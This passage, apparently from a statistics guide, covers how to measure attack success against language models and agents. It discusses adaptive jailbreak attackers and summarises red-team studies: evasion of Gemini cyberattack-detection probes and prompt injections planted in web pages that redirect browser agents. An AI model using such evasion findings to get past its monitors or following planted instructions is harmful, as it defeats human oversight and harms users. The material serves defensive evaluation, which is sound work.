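Later rates are less precise because fewer runs remain. Four successes in 74 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 13%, so the small rise at the fifth attempt could easily be chance.

The table combines goals at the same attempt number. This is valid, but the result describes a goal picked at random from the set, not any particular goal. To learn how the chance of success changes across attempts for one goal, the tester would need many fresh runs at that goal.

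The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, where hₜ is called the hazard. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser. For each of 176 harmful prompts, an automated tester tries up to ten plans, each with up to ten conversational turns, and stops at the first success. The budget on the paper's curves is the number of plans, so a budget of ten can mean as many as 100 queries. The tester adapts within each plan, but it writes all ten plans before seeing any answer, so from one plan to the next the test is closer to a fixed list than to an adaptive attack.

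### Runs that end too soon

If every run ends in success or reaches the full budget, the formula gives the same result as a simple count. The factors in the table are 90/100, 83/90, 78/83, 74/78 and 70/74, and their product cancels to 70/100. The formula becomes useful when some runs end early for another reason, such as a rate limit or a crash.

Suppose 100 runs each have a budget of three attempts. Ten succeed on the first attempt, and a rate limit cuts off 30 of the remaining 90. Of the 60 that continue, 12 succeed on the second attempt and another 12 on the third. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives 34%, which is too low because some would have succeeded. Leaving them out gives 34 of 70, or 49%, which is too high because only runs that had failed once could be interrupted. The conditional rates are 10 of 100, 12 of 60 and 12 of 48, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75,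 or 46%.

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Talokar and colleagues use for their curves. A run that ends without a success is called censored. In the example, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 5.0 if all 100 runs had been complete. The estimator also requires that censoring be unrelated to a run's chance of success. If a service suspends the accounts that come closest to a forbidden answer, the remaining runs are less likely to succeed, and the estimate will be too low.

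The same table can help a tester decide whether to continue. After three attempts, 78 goals are still unmet. Eight of them are met in the next two attempts, so the chance of meeting an unmet goal by continuing that far is about 10%. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses this kind of ratio to warn that a chatbot under pressure may be about to abandon a correct answer.

The formula cannot estimate the success rate for more attempts than were observed. An adaptive tester who has failed five times may be close to a solution or out of ideas, and the first five conditional rates don't show which. Two separate runs of five attempts cannot replace one run of ten, because the second run doesn't use what the tester learned in the first.

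### Why the conditional rate falls without any adaptation

The conditional rates in the table fall from 10% to about 5%. The rate falls even when every goal's chance of success stays the same, because the easy goals succeed early and leave the sample. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that later queries were worse or that the model became more cautious.

Of the 100 goals in an earlier example, 20 have a 50% chance of success on every attempt and 80 have none. On average, ten succeed on the first attempt, a rate of 10%. Only ten of the remaining 90 can succeed, and five of them do on the second attempt, a rate of 5.6%. The rates on the next three attempts are 2.9%, 1.5% and 0.8%. A goal that has failed five times is almost certainly one of the 80 impossible ones.

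Doctors know this effect from couples who are trying to conceive. Couples with a high chance per menstrual cycle tend to conceive early, so the average chance among those still trying goes down. van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, describe a model in which each couple's own chance stays constant and the chances vary between couples according to a beta distribution. If μ is the average chance at the start and θ measures how much couples differ, the average after s failures is

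μ / (1 + s × θ).

Their simulations used the beta model from the previous section, with μ = α/(α + β) and θ = 1/(α + β). In most of them θ was 0.15, so after 13 failed cycles the average chance of success would be about a third of its initial value.

A falling curve therefore doesn't show that adaptation is useless. Suppose the tester learns from each refusal, so the chance of success on the 20 possible goals rises from 50% to 60% and then 70%, while the other 80 stay impossible. The conditional rate over all goals still falls, from 10% to 6.7% to 3.3%. But the any-success rate after three attempts is 18.8%, compared with 17.5% if the chance had stayed at 50%.

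A clear rise is more informative. If each goal's chance of success stayed constant, selection could only lower the average or leave it level, so a rise too large to be noise means the chance increased on at least some goals. Reading the answers may have caused the increase, but a fixed list with its strongest queries at the end would produce the same pattern, so telling the two explanations apart requires a controlled comparison.

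### Comparing later attempts of two strategies

Selection can make a better strategy look worse. Suppose 50 goals are moderately hard and 50 are very hard. The weaker strategy succeeds on 40% of attempts at the moderately hard goals and 5% of attempts at the very hard ones. The stronger strategy is twice as likely to succeed on each goal, with rates of 80% and 10%.

| Attempt | Conditional rate, weaker strategy | Conditional rate, stronger strategy |
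|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 13.3% |

By the third attempt, the stronger strategy has the lower conditional success rate because it has already succeeded on most of the easier goals. Its any-success rate at three attempts is still higher, at 63% against 46%. Later conditional rates are calculated over different sets of goals for each strategy, even if both started with the same ones.

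*The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* derives a related result for medical studies. When an exposure affects people with the same initial risk to different degrees, those whose risk it raises most tend to drop out first, so the ratio of the exposed group's hazard to the unexposed group's gradually falls below the exposure's average effect.

The simplest remedy is to compare any-success rates, which count every goal from the first attempt. Another is to compare strategies within each goal. Talokar and colleagues compare languages this way, giving each harmful task its own baseline curve and assuming that changing the language multiplies the hazard by a constant. For one open-weight model, they estimate that Telugu multiplies the hazard by between 0.44 and 0.74 relative to English. Using separate baselines removes differences in difficulty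 between tasks, but the method relies on the multiplier staying the same from one plan to the next.

That assumption failed in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They asked nine models questions from a set of 700, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and challenged that answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert. They recorded when each model first gave a wrong answer. A sudden change in the wording of the user's messages was associated with a much higher risk of failure, and its effect varied over the conversation. Greater cumulative change since the start was associated with a lower risk, which Li and colleagues interpret as the models adapting.

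Selection could also explain the lower risk. Conversations more often reach later rounds when the model was unlikely to change its answer from the start. The statistical models that Li and colleagues describe account for the subject, difficulty band and language model, but have no term for unmeasured differences between questions. They offer a second analysis as confirmation, but it summarises each conversation as a whole. If the summary ends when the model fails, longer conversations will have accumulated more change simply because they lasted longer. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change lasted a median of only 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. The evidence for adaptation is therefore weak, although the survival method is sound.

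### Stopping at the first success distorts the pooled rate

Most adaptive testers stop a run when it succeeds. Easy goals then get few attempts and hard goals get the full budget, so hard goals are overrepresented in the pooled sample.

In the example with 20 possible goals and 80 impossible ones, a budget of five gives each impossible goal five attempts, or 400 in total. Each possible goal gets 1.94 attempts on average, or about 39 in total. The test produces about 19.4 successes in 439 attempts, a pooled rate of 4.4%. The single-query rate is 10% and the any-success rate at five is 19.4%, so the pooled rate estimates neither.

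The error is easy to miss at the budget used, five attempts, because putting 4.4% into the independence formula gives 20.2%, close to the true 19.4%. At ten attempts, the formula gives 36%, but the true rate is 20%. The formula assumes that the goals that remain after five failures are as easy as the average goal in the pool, but nearly all of them are impossible.

Averaging the success share of each run instead overestimates the single-query rate. A run that succeeds on its first attempt has a share of 100%, and one that succeeds on its second has 50%. The average in this example is 13.8%, so the same records can give an estimate of either 4.4% or 13.8% when the true rate is 10%. Using only the first attempt from each run gives a correct estimate.

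The 4.4% results from stopping combined with either unequal chances of success across goals or adaptation. If all goals had the same constant chance, the pooled rate would approach that chance as the number of runs grew, even if each run stopped at its first success. Stopping also depends on the judge's label and, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, can change which answers the model generates.

### Attempts in an adaptive run have an order

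The pass@k estimator averages over every subset of k samples. This is valid only if the samples are interchangeable, and the attempts in an adaptive run are not.

Suppose a tester makes ten adaptive attempts at a goal, fails eight times, and succeeds on the last two after working out what was wrong. The first five attempts all failed, so the any-success result for a budget of five is a failure. But the estimator uses only the count of two successes in ten, and it gives 78% for a budget of five because 196 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts include at least one success. It would give the same estimate if the two successes had come first, although the any-success result would then be a success.

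The tester could not have made only attempts 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10, because attempt 9 drew on the answers to attempts 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The estimator is still valid for whole runs that start fresh. If two of ten runs at a goal succeed, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − C(8, 3)/C(10, 3), or 53%. This figure applies to an opponent who makes three fresh runs and does not cover one who makes a single run three times as long.

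### Standard errors for attempts at the same goal

Pooling also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose the tester makes all five attempts at each of the 100 goals, even after one succeeds, and the attempts at each goal are independent. The pooled success rate then correctly estimates the single-query rate of 10%. Treating all 500 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the correct standard error is 2.2 points.

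The difference arises because the outcomes of attempts at the same goal are correlated. If the first attempt at a goal succeeds, the goal must be one of the 20 where success is possible, so the next attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding rather than 10%. Five attempts at one goal therefore give less information about goals in general than single attempts at five goals.

The ratio of the correct variance to the pooled variance is the design effect. With m attempts at every goal, it is

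1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same goal. In the example, ρ is 0.44 and the design effect is 2.8, so the 500 attempts are worth about 180 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that works without estimating ρ first. It starts with the squared standard error for independent data and adds a correction for each pair of results in the same group, or cluster. If sᵢ is the result of attempt i, s̄ the overall average and N the number of attempts, then

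SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different attempts at the same goal. A pair adds to the total if both results are above average or both below it, and subtracts if one is above and one below. If results within a goal are unrelated, the corrections roughly cancel.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the formula to three ordinary tests of language models. One has 9,622 reading questions about only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. The ratio was 1.9 for a test that asks the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.1 for a third test, which has fewer questions per passage. The threefold ratio came from different questions that shared a passage, although *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for such calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling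 of the same item. Miller separately warns that a standard error calculated by pooling repeated answers is invalid.

Repeated attacks on a few goals can have a much larger design effect. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a single-query rate of 49.9% for one attack on a Llama model, with an interval from 43.8% to 56.0%. The study made 10,000 draws for each combination of attack and model. Treating these as independent would have given a margin of one point either way, about a sixth of the published margin. The paper found that some goals succeeded on nearly every draw and many others only rarely, so most draws repeated what earlier draws on the same goal had shown.

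Different wordings of one request also form a cluster. Talokar and colleagues tested 176 prompts, four versions of each of 44 tasks, and their formulas treat the prompts as independent. For GPT-5.1 without hints about the available tools, they report a success rate of 49.8%, plus or minus 10.2 points, based on 88 prompts (two versions of each task). The usual formula for 88 independent prompts gives a similar margin of 10.4 points. If the two versions of a task always had the same outcome, the correct margin would be 14.8 points. The true margin is probably between 10.4 and 14.8 points.

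Li and colleagues cluster their standard errors by conversation, which accounts for dependence between turns. But the same question appears in conversations with all nine models, and a question that is hard for one model may well be hard for others. Clustering by question would account for both kinds of dependence.

A wider interval doesn't correct a biased estimate. If each run stops at its first success, clustering by goal gives a reasonable margin around the estimate of 4.4%, but the single-query rate is actually 10%.

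### Making the run the unit of analysis

A tester can safely treat whether an adaptive run reached the goal within the budget as a single observation. Dependence between the run's attempts then doesn't matter, because they all belong to the same observation. With one run at each of n goals, the any-success rate A has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n), which is 4.6 percentage points for 30 successes in 100 runs.

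Several runs per goal show how much the outcome depends on chance. The runs must be independent, so each needs a new conversation, new random seeds for the tested model and any model that writes the queries, and a query writer with no memory of earlier runs. If an automated attacker saves successful approaches and reuses them, later runs depend on earlier ones, even when the goals differ. The tester then has to either clear this memory before every run or treat the whole series of goals as one observation and repeat the series.

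To calculate the any-success rate, the tester finds the share of successful runs for each goal and averages these shares. The standard error is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of goals. The tester can also find an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing goals at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, taking every run of each goal drawn, and recalculating the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual attempts instead would again wrongly treat attempts in the same run as independent.

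In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this method for a different privacy problem. They test whether a language model provider could work out a customer's confidential profit margins from queries with disguised numbers. For one disguise, the share of margins recovered rose from 25.0% after one query to 59.4% after 16 linked queries. They tested 60 invented firms with three random seeds each and resampled whole firms rather than queries.

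Separating the variation between goals from the variation between restarts shows where more testing would help. Let B be the variance between goals in the true chance that a run succeeds, W the average variance between runs at the same goal, and R the number of runs per goal. Then

SE² = (B + W/R) / n.

Miller uses the same breakdown for repeated answers to ordinary questions. More restarts reduce only the second term, while more goals reduce both.

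Suppose a tester makes two runs at each of 50 goals. Eight goals succeed both times, six succeed once, and 36 never do. The any-success rate is 22%. If m is a goal's share of successful runs, the tester estimates W by averaging m(1 − m) × R/(R − 1) over the goals, which gives 0.06. The sample variance of m is 0.144. Subtracting W/R leaves 0.114 for B, so differences between goals account for about four fifths of the uncertainty. These values predict the standard error of other designs:

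| Goals | Runs per goal | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.8 points |

One run at each of 100 goals gives a more precise estimate than four runs at each of 50, and takes half as many runs. Restarts matter more if the tester cares only about these 50 goals, as when checking whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a fixed list. B then no longer contributes to the standard error, which is 2.4 points with two runs per goal. The tester should state whether the interval applies only to these goals or to goals in general, since the two intervals here differ in width by a factor of two.

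### When nothing succeeds

Suppose a tester makes five adaptive queries for each of 20 goals and none succeeds. The usual standard error is zero, and every bootstrap sample also contains no successes, so both methods give an interval from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* calls this interval degenerate and gives an exact upper bound instead.

Such a bound is the highest true rate at which the chance of seeing no successes is still at least 5%. With n independent observations, it is the rate r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large.

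Pooling treats the test as 100 observations and gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per query. But 10% of the goals in the population might succeed on the first query every time, while the rest never do. A random sample of 20 goals has a 12% chance of including none that succeed, in which case all 100 queries would fail. The data are therefore compatible with a single-query success rate of 10%, more than three times the pooled bound.

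The test's 20 runs support the claim that the chance of a run succeeding within five attempts is at most 13.9%. The single-query rate can't be higher than that, because a success on the first attempt is also a success within five. But the data don't justify dividing the 13.9% among the five queries, since all the risk could lie in the first query or in the last.

The bound falls only as the tester adds goals. Even 50 failed runs at each of the 20 goals would leave it at 13.9% for goals in general, although the tester would learn a great deal about those 20. Bringing it down to 3% takes 99 goals without a success. *Depth, Not Breadth* gets a bound of 3.6% from 100 goals because it uses the stricter two-sided convention, which allows a 2.5% chance instead of 5%. Counting all 10,000 draws as independent would have produced 0.04%.

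### Ending the whole test early

A tester who analyses whole runs can safely stop each run at its first success. But ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests lose their guarantees if the tester ends the entire test when the results look good enough, which *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) calls optional stopping. The guarantees also fail under what the paper calls optional continuation, where researchers add data because the first results were promising.

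A tester who computes an ordinary 95% interval at five equally spaced points has about a 14% chance, rather than 5%, that at least one of the intervals misses the true rate. If the tester stops at whichever check supports the desired conclusion, the published interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Treating each run as the unit of analysis doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from choosing how many runs to make after seeing results.

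One solution is to fix the number of goals beforehand. Another is to use methods that remain valid no matter when the test ends. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent work in statistics, explains the main such method, which uses e-values, in terms of betting. An e-value is the money a gambler holds after betting against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. A large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

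Suppose the hypothesis is that a run succeeds on at most 10% of goals. The gambler starts with one unit, triples the total after each successful run and keeps seven ninths of it after each failure. If the true rate is 10%, each bet multiplies the total by 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1 on average, so the gambler expects no gain. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most one in 20. Four successes and five failures bring the total to about 23, so the tester could stop after nine runs and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Each bet needs a newly drawn goal, because a second run at a goal that has just succeeded would have more than a 10% chance of success even if the hypothesis were true.

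*Safe Testing* (2019) shows that tests based on such running totals keep their error guarantee under optional stopping. The corresponding intervals, called confidence sequences, hold at every sample size at once, but are usually wider than an ordinary interval at any one size. Turner (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, develops them for comparing two groups within several subpopulations, which could be types of forbidden request. Bayesian methods don't automatically avoid the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are unaffected by stopping rules only under certain conditions.

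### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is correct if the tester makes one attempt at each goal, since there are no repeated attempts to group by goal. It is also correct if each attempt pursues a new goal drawn at random, as the previous section showed. Feng and colleagues consider a stream of harmful and harmless requests to a model. Only the harmful ones count towards the budget, so a stream of 1,000 requests, one in ten of them harmful, carries roughly the risk of 100 attempts.

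Pooling also works if every goal has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent. If the chances differ but each goal receives the same number of independent attempts, with no stopping, the pooled share still estimates the single-query rate, and only its standard error needs correcting.

A tester can check whether all goals have the same success rate by counting how many had no successes, one success, and so on. In the example with 60 successes in 500 attempts, a shared rate would be 12% per attempt. About 53 of the 100 goals should then have had no success in five attempts, but 70 had none. Four goals had five successes each, and with a shared rate the chance of even one such goal among 100 would be about one in 400.

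## Testing whether adaptation beats repetition

If a tester gives an adaptive method ten attempts and a plain request only one, the adaptive method may do better because it learns from the answers or because it had ten chances. To tell which, the tester needs to know how often at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded without any learning.

*AutoAdv* (2025) presents an automated attack that revises its own queries. It reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and credits the increase to the adaptive exchange. But the extra attempts alone could explain the whole increase. If all goals were equally hard, five independent attempts would reach 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of them. Real goals differ in difficulty, so repetition would probably reach fewer, but the two published rates aren't enough to calculate how many fewer.

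An unequal budget can also put the adaptive method at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 answers per request from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and reported a success rate of 89%. They reported 31% for GCG, an automated search that revises a query over 500 steps. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, sampling could succeed on any of the 392 answers, while GCG got only one answer, to the query from its last step. They suggest checking 392 of GCG's 500 queries.

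*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that little systematic work compares multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions. It compares five of them with the same limits on turns, retries and interactions with the tested model. Equal limits allow a fair ranking of adaptive methods, but a tester also has to compare a method with repetition to show that it gains from adapting.

### A matched-budget test

The test has two arms. In the adaptive arm, the tester makes up to k attempts at each goal and uses earlier answers to choose the next query. In the repetition arm, the tester makes the first attempt up to k times, starting fresh each time. Both arms use the same goals, tested model, settings and judge, and count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds.

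Repeating the first attempt includes repeating how the tester produced the query. If an attacker model drafts the query, the repetition arm should request a new draft each time, because resending one draft would represent a weaker opponent. If the method starts from a fixed text, the tester can run one baseline that resends the text and another in which the attacker model rewrites it k times without seeing any answers. Only the rewriting baseline can show whether a gain comes from feedback or just from better writing.

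The repetition arm often needs no extra queries. Twenty adaptive runs at a goal contain 20 independent first attempts, which are enough to estimate the success rate of repetition at any budget k up to 20 with the subset estimator. The adaptive rate is the share of the 20 runs that succeed within k attempts. Both arms then give the same estimate at a budget of one, and any gap at larger budgets comes from what the adaptive method did after its first failure.

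The tester should take the difference between the two arms' rates for each goal and then average the differences. Suppose repetition averages 50% across 100 goals and adaptation averages 45%, and the rates for individual goals have a standard deviation of 40 points in each arm. If the tester treated the arms as unrelated samples, the five-point difference would have a standard error of 5.7 points. But goals that are easy in one arm are usually easy in the other. If the two arms' rates have a correlation of 0.8 across goals, pairing them by goal reduces the standard error to 2.5 points.

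Analyzing each goal separately also reveals patterns that an average over goals hides. Adaptation might help on hard goals, where repetition has almost no chance, but waste attempts on easy ones. Conditional success rates averaged over all goals would be misleading here because they fall as the easy goals drop out.

An adaptive method can require more model calls than a fixed one even when both send the same number of queries to the tested model. After a failed attempt, it may call one model to review the answer and another to write the next query, while resending a fixed text requires neither. Matching the number of queries to the tested model makes sense if the service limits or monitors the attacker's queries. Matching the total number of model calls, or the total price, makes sense if the attacker has little money. A method can do better than its rival on one comparison and worse on the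 other, so the tester should report both.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that multi-turn tests report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task. The number of turns and the definition of success should be the same in both arms. The signals the attacker sees will differ because the test is about the effect of feedback, so the report should state exactly what information the adaptive attacker received after each failure.

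An adaptive method sometimes ends with one preferred query, and the tester then needs to measure how well it works. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) separates adaptation from selection, which means picking the best query after seeing all the outcomes. Selection inflates the measured success rate. If ten queries each succeed 20% of the time and each is tried ten times, the best observed rate will be about 41% on average. The paper's adaptive attackers choose a query on one set of reruns, and the researchers score it on another. With that safeguard, an attacker that knew which model it faced lowered by 19.6 percentage points the rate at which GPT-5.4 showed that it had recognised a planted instruction. This measures recognition rather than harm, but it shows that a choice based on earlier answers can carry over to new ones.

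### Repetition won in a test at Google

Google DeepMind ran nearly this test while developing monitors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test whether the monitor could be evaded, the team gave an attacker model up to ten turns per request. At each turn the attacker saw the history of its run, including whether earlier attempts had passed the monitor and whether an automatic judge had rated them successful. The team ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests.

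For each request, the team took the share of the 20 runs that succeeded on the first turn and used the formula for independent attempts to estimate how often repeating that turn would succeed at least once. They added up these estimates over the 100 requests and compared the total with the adaptive procedure's. Repetition had the higher total at every budget from two turns to ten, so the team dropped the later turns and used a single turn for its main results.

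The estimate for repetition was, if anything, too low, because this formula gives a low result on average when applied to an observed share. For a request with a 5% chance of success per first turn, ten repeats succeed at least once 40% of the time, but the formula applied to 20 observations gives 34% on average. Removing this bias would tend to widen repetition's lead.

The definition of success also made the comparison fairer. An attempt succeeded only if it passed the monitor and the judge rated the answer at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. Without the second condition, a method could succeed by gradually making a harmful request harmless, and a method that revises a query nine times has more chances to do that.

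Kramár and colleagues then tried to improve the attacker model's instructions using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs. First-turn success rose from 20% to 26%, but repetition still beat the adaptive procedure at every budget above one. Learning from past attempts helped here by improving the first query for all requests before the test began. The queries used in that search don't count towards the ten turns.

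Adaptation beat repetition in only one variant, where the attacker also saw three randomly chosen successful and failed attacks from other runs. The margin was negligible, and the team judged that it didn't justify the added complexity and computation. The variant also had an advantage that a single opponent would lack, because the other runs pursued the same request. Whenever the attacker saw a successful example, someone making all 20 runs would already have reached the goal.

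The result applies to one attacker design, requests about cyberattacks, one monitored system and at most ten turns. A better attacker or more detailed feedback might reverse it. Kramár and colleagues add that the result doesn't contradict the published results for PAIR, a method that uses one language model to refine attacks on another, because that work didn't include a repetition baseline. Without that baseline, PAIR's published success rates can't show how much the refinement contributes.

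### Up to 64 attempts against browser agents

Adaptation looks much more powerful in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested browser agents, which are language models that read web pages and carry out tasks for a user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a page to redirect the agent. Here a goal is something the attacker wants the agent to do during a given task, and an attempt is one version of the planted text.

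The team tested seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used an existing injection, usually one found on a real website. If it failed, one model reviewed what had gone wrong and another rewrote the injection. The run continued until an attempt succeeded or reached the limit of 64 attempts. The team reset the environment before each attempt, so the agent kept no memory of earlier ones.

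The success rate rose from 0.49% on the first attempt to 65.23% within 64 attempts for GPT-5.5, and from 2.05% to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that replaying fixed injections substantially understates the risk from an attacker who can revise them. But they replayed each injection only once, so their comparison changed both the number of attempts and the strategy.

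Partly separating adaptation from repetition doesn't require new experiments. If s is the average first-attempt success rate across tasks, 64 independent repeats of the original injections can succeed on at most 1 − (1 − s)⁶⁴ of the tasks. This is an upper bound because the formula overstates the rate whenever tasks differ in difficulty. An adaptive result above the bound can't come from resending the original text, but a result below it could be better or worse than repetition.

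The first-attempt rates are small, so the ceilings are uncertain. GPT-5.5's rate is based on five successes in 1,024 tasks, with an exact 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.14%. The table shows the range of ceilings that each interval implies.

| Agent | First attempt | Ceiling for 64 repeats | 95% interval for the ceiling | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 10–52% | 65% |
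| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 13–56% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 13–56% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 56–87% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 72–93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 72–93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 85–97% | 94% |

GPT-5.5's adaptive rate has a margin of about three points, so it lies well above the highest plausible ceiling. The same is true of Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. For these three agents, the revised injections succeeded more often than repeating the originals could have.

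Sonnet 5's adaptive rate of 31% doesn't show whether adaptation did better or worse than repetition would have. Repeating the original injections could have produced any rate from about 2%, if they could never work beyond the 21 tasks where they succeeded, up to the ceiling of 73%. Distinguishing a large gain from a large loss would require running a repetition arm.

At 64 attempts, the ceilings for the last three agents are so high that there is little room to exceed them. The adaptive success rate is just above the ceiling's interval for DeepSeek V3.1 and inside it for the two Gemini models. The advantage of adaptation is easier to see with fewer attempts. Against Flash-Lite, adaptive attempts had succeeded on 79% of tasks after eight attempts, when the ceiling for repetition was 28%, or 36% at the top of its interval. Adding a detector that screened each page lowered the first-attempt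 rate to 1.37% and the rate after eight attempts to 60%, still far above the repetition ceiling of 10%.

Exceeding the ceiling doesn't prove that feedback caused the gain. The original injections weren't written for these agents or tasks, and the models that rewrote them, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, might have improved them without seeing any failures. The study lacks the rewriting baseline, which would allow up to 64 independent rewrites with no feedback. It also mentions an initial memory and a "transfer bank". If these supplied attacks that had worked on other tasks, some of the learning happened outside the 64 attempts.

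The extra model calls also narrow the advantage. A run that uses all 64 attempts needs a review and a rewrite after each of the first 63 failures, so it uses a model at least 190 times. With 190 repeats of the original injection, the ceiling for GPT-5.5 would be 61%, with an interval reaching 89%, so the adaptive rate of 65% would no longer clearly exceed it. Kimi K2's adaptive rate of 95% would still clearly exceed its ceiling, whose interval reaches 91%. This comparison is harsh on the adaptive method because it counts each attempt as one model call, and a browser agent may make many calls during an attempt.

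The seven rows are also not independent experiments, because the agents faced the same tasks. The attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 27.7% of tasks (284). If success against one agent were unrelated to success against the others, this would have happened on about 12%.

### Plain resampling as a baseline

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but tried their baseline, the unmodified request, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later repeated the baseline, sampling 50 answers to each of the study's 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests.

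The best method in the original study reached 88% on the same model, plus or minus four points, and most others stayed below 60%. With only 160 requests, the resampling figure has a margin of about six points, which is too wide to tell whether resampling or the best method did better. The two studies also used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most answers. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and reports the best of k attempts should first show that it beats k plain resamples. A stronger baseline would also randomly change the wording each time.

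The 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 was, because many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests labelled as political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model may refuse such requests on most tries and answer them on a few, which favours repetition. The comparison might differ for requests that a model almost never answers. Resampling at a temperature of 2.0 also requires control over that setting.

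### What feedback could save in theory

In the best case, how much could feedback reduce the number of queries? Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an effort to discover a hidden property of the model. Each answer gives a clue, and the mutual information, I, measures in bits how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the property on average. If ε is the acceptable chance of being wrong, their main result is that the best attacker needs a number of queries of order

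log(1/ε) / I.

Doubling the information per answer would halve the number of queries needed, and reducing ε would increase that number only slowly. If the answers carry almost no information, the attacker reportedly needs roughly 1/ε queries. For an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 1,000 queries, compared with about ten if each answer gives one bit.

A simple example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the hidden property is yes or no with equal probability, and each answer indicates the correct value 75% of the time. An attacker who keeps asking until one value leads by five answers needs about ten answers on average and is wrong 0.4% of the time. Waiting for a lead of seven takes about 14 answers and reduces the error to 0.05%, so about four more queries make an error about nine times less likely. Kaneko and Baldwin use this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test,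 to show that an attacker can achieve the logarithmic rate.

The proof assumes a yes-or-no property that stays fixed while the attacker asks questions, with both values equally likely. It also assumes that the clues are independent once the property's value is known and that they all follow the same distribution. Answers within one conversation may violate these assumptions because each depends on what came before.

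The 1/ε figure appears in the introduction, but the theorems don't establish it, and the abstract describes the contrast as quadratic against logarithmic. The lower bound also can't hold in general. If the property is a coin flip and each answer reveals it exactly, one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for an error of one in a thousand. The logarithmic rate is safest read as a description of what an attacker can achieve with noisy but useful clues.

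More importantly, an any-success rate measures whether any attempt obtains a forbidden answer, which is different from discovering a property. Repetition can produce such an answer even if nothing is learned from earlier attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, reducing the chance that all attempts fail to 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes 22, 44 and 66 attempts, respectively. Even without feedback, the number of attempts needed grows only logarithmically with the inverse of the allowed failure probability.

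The number of attempts needed grows much faster when goals differ in difficulty. Under the beta model with α = 1 and β = 9, the average success rate is again 10%, but leaving only 10%, 1% or 0.1% of goals unreached takes 81, 891 or 8,991 attempts, which is growth of roughly 1/ε. The contrast between 1/ε and log(1/ε) can therefore come from the mix of goals as well as from a lack of feedback, so a tester can't tell from the shape of the curve alone whether an attacker is learning.

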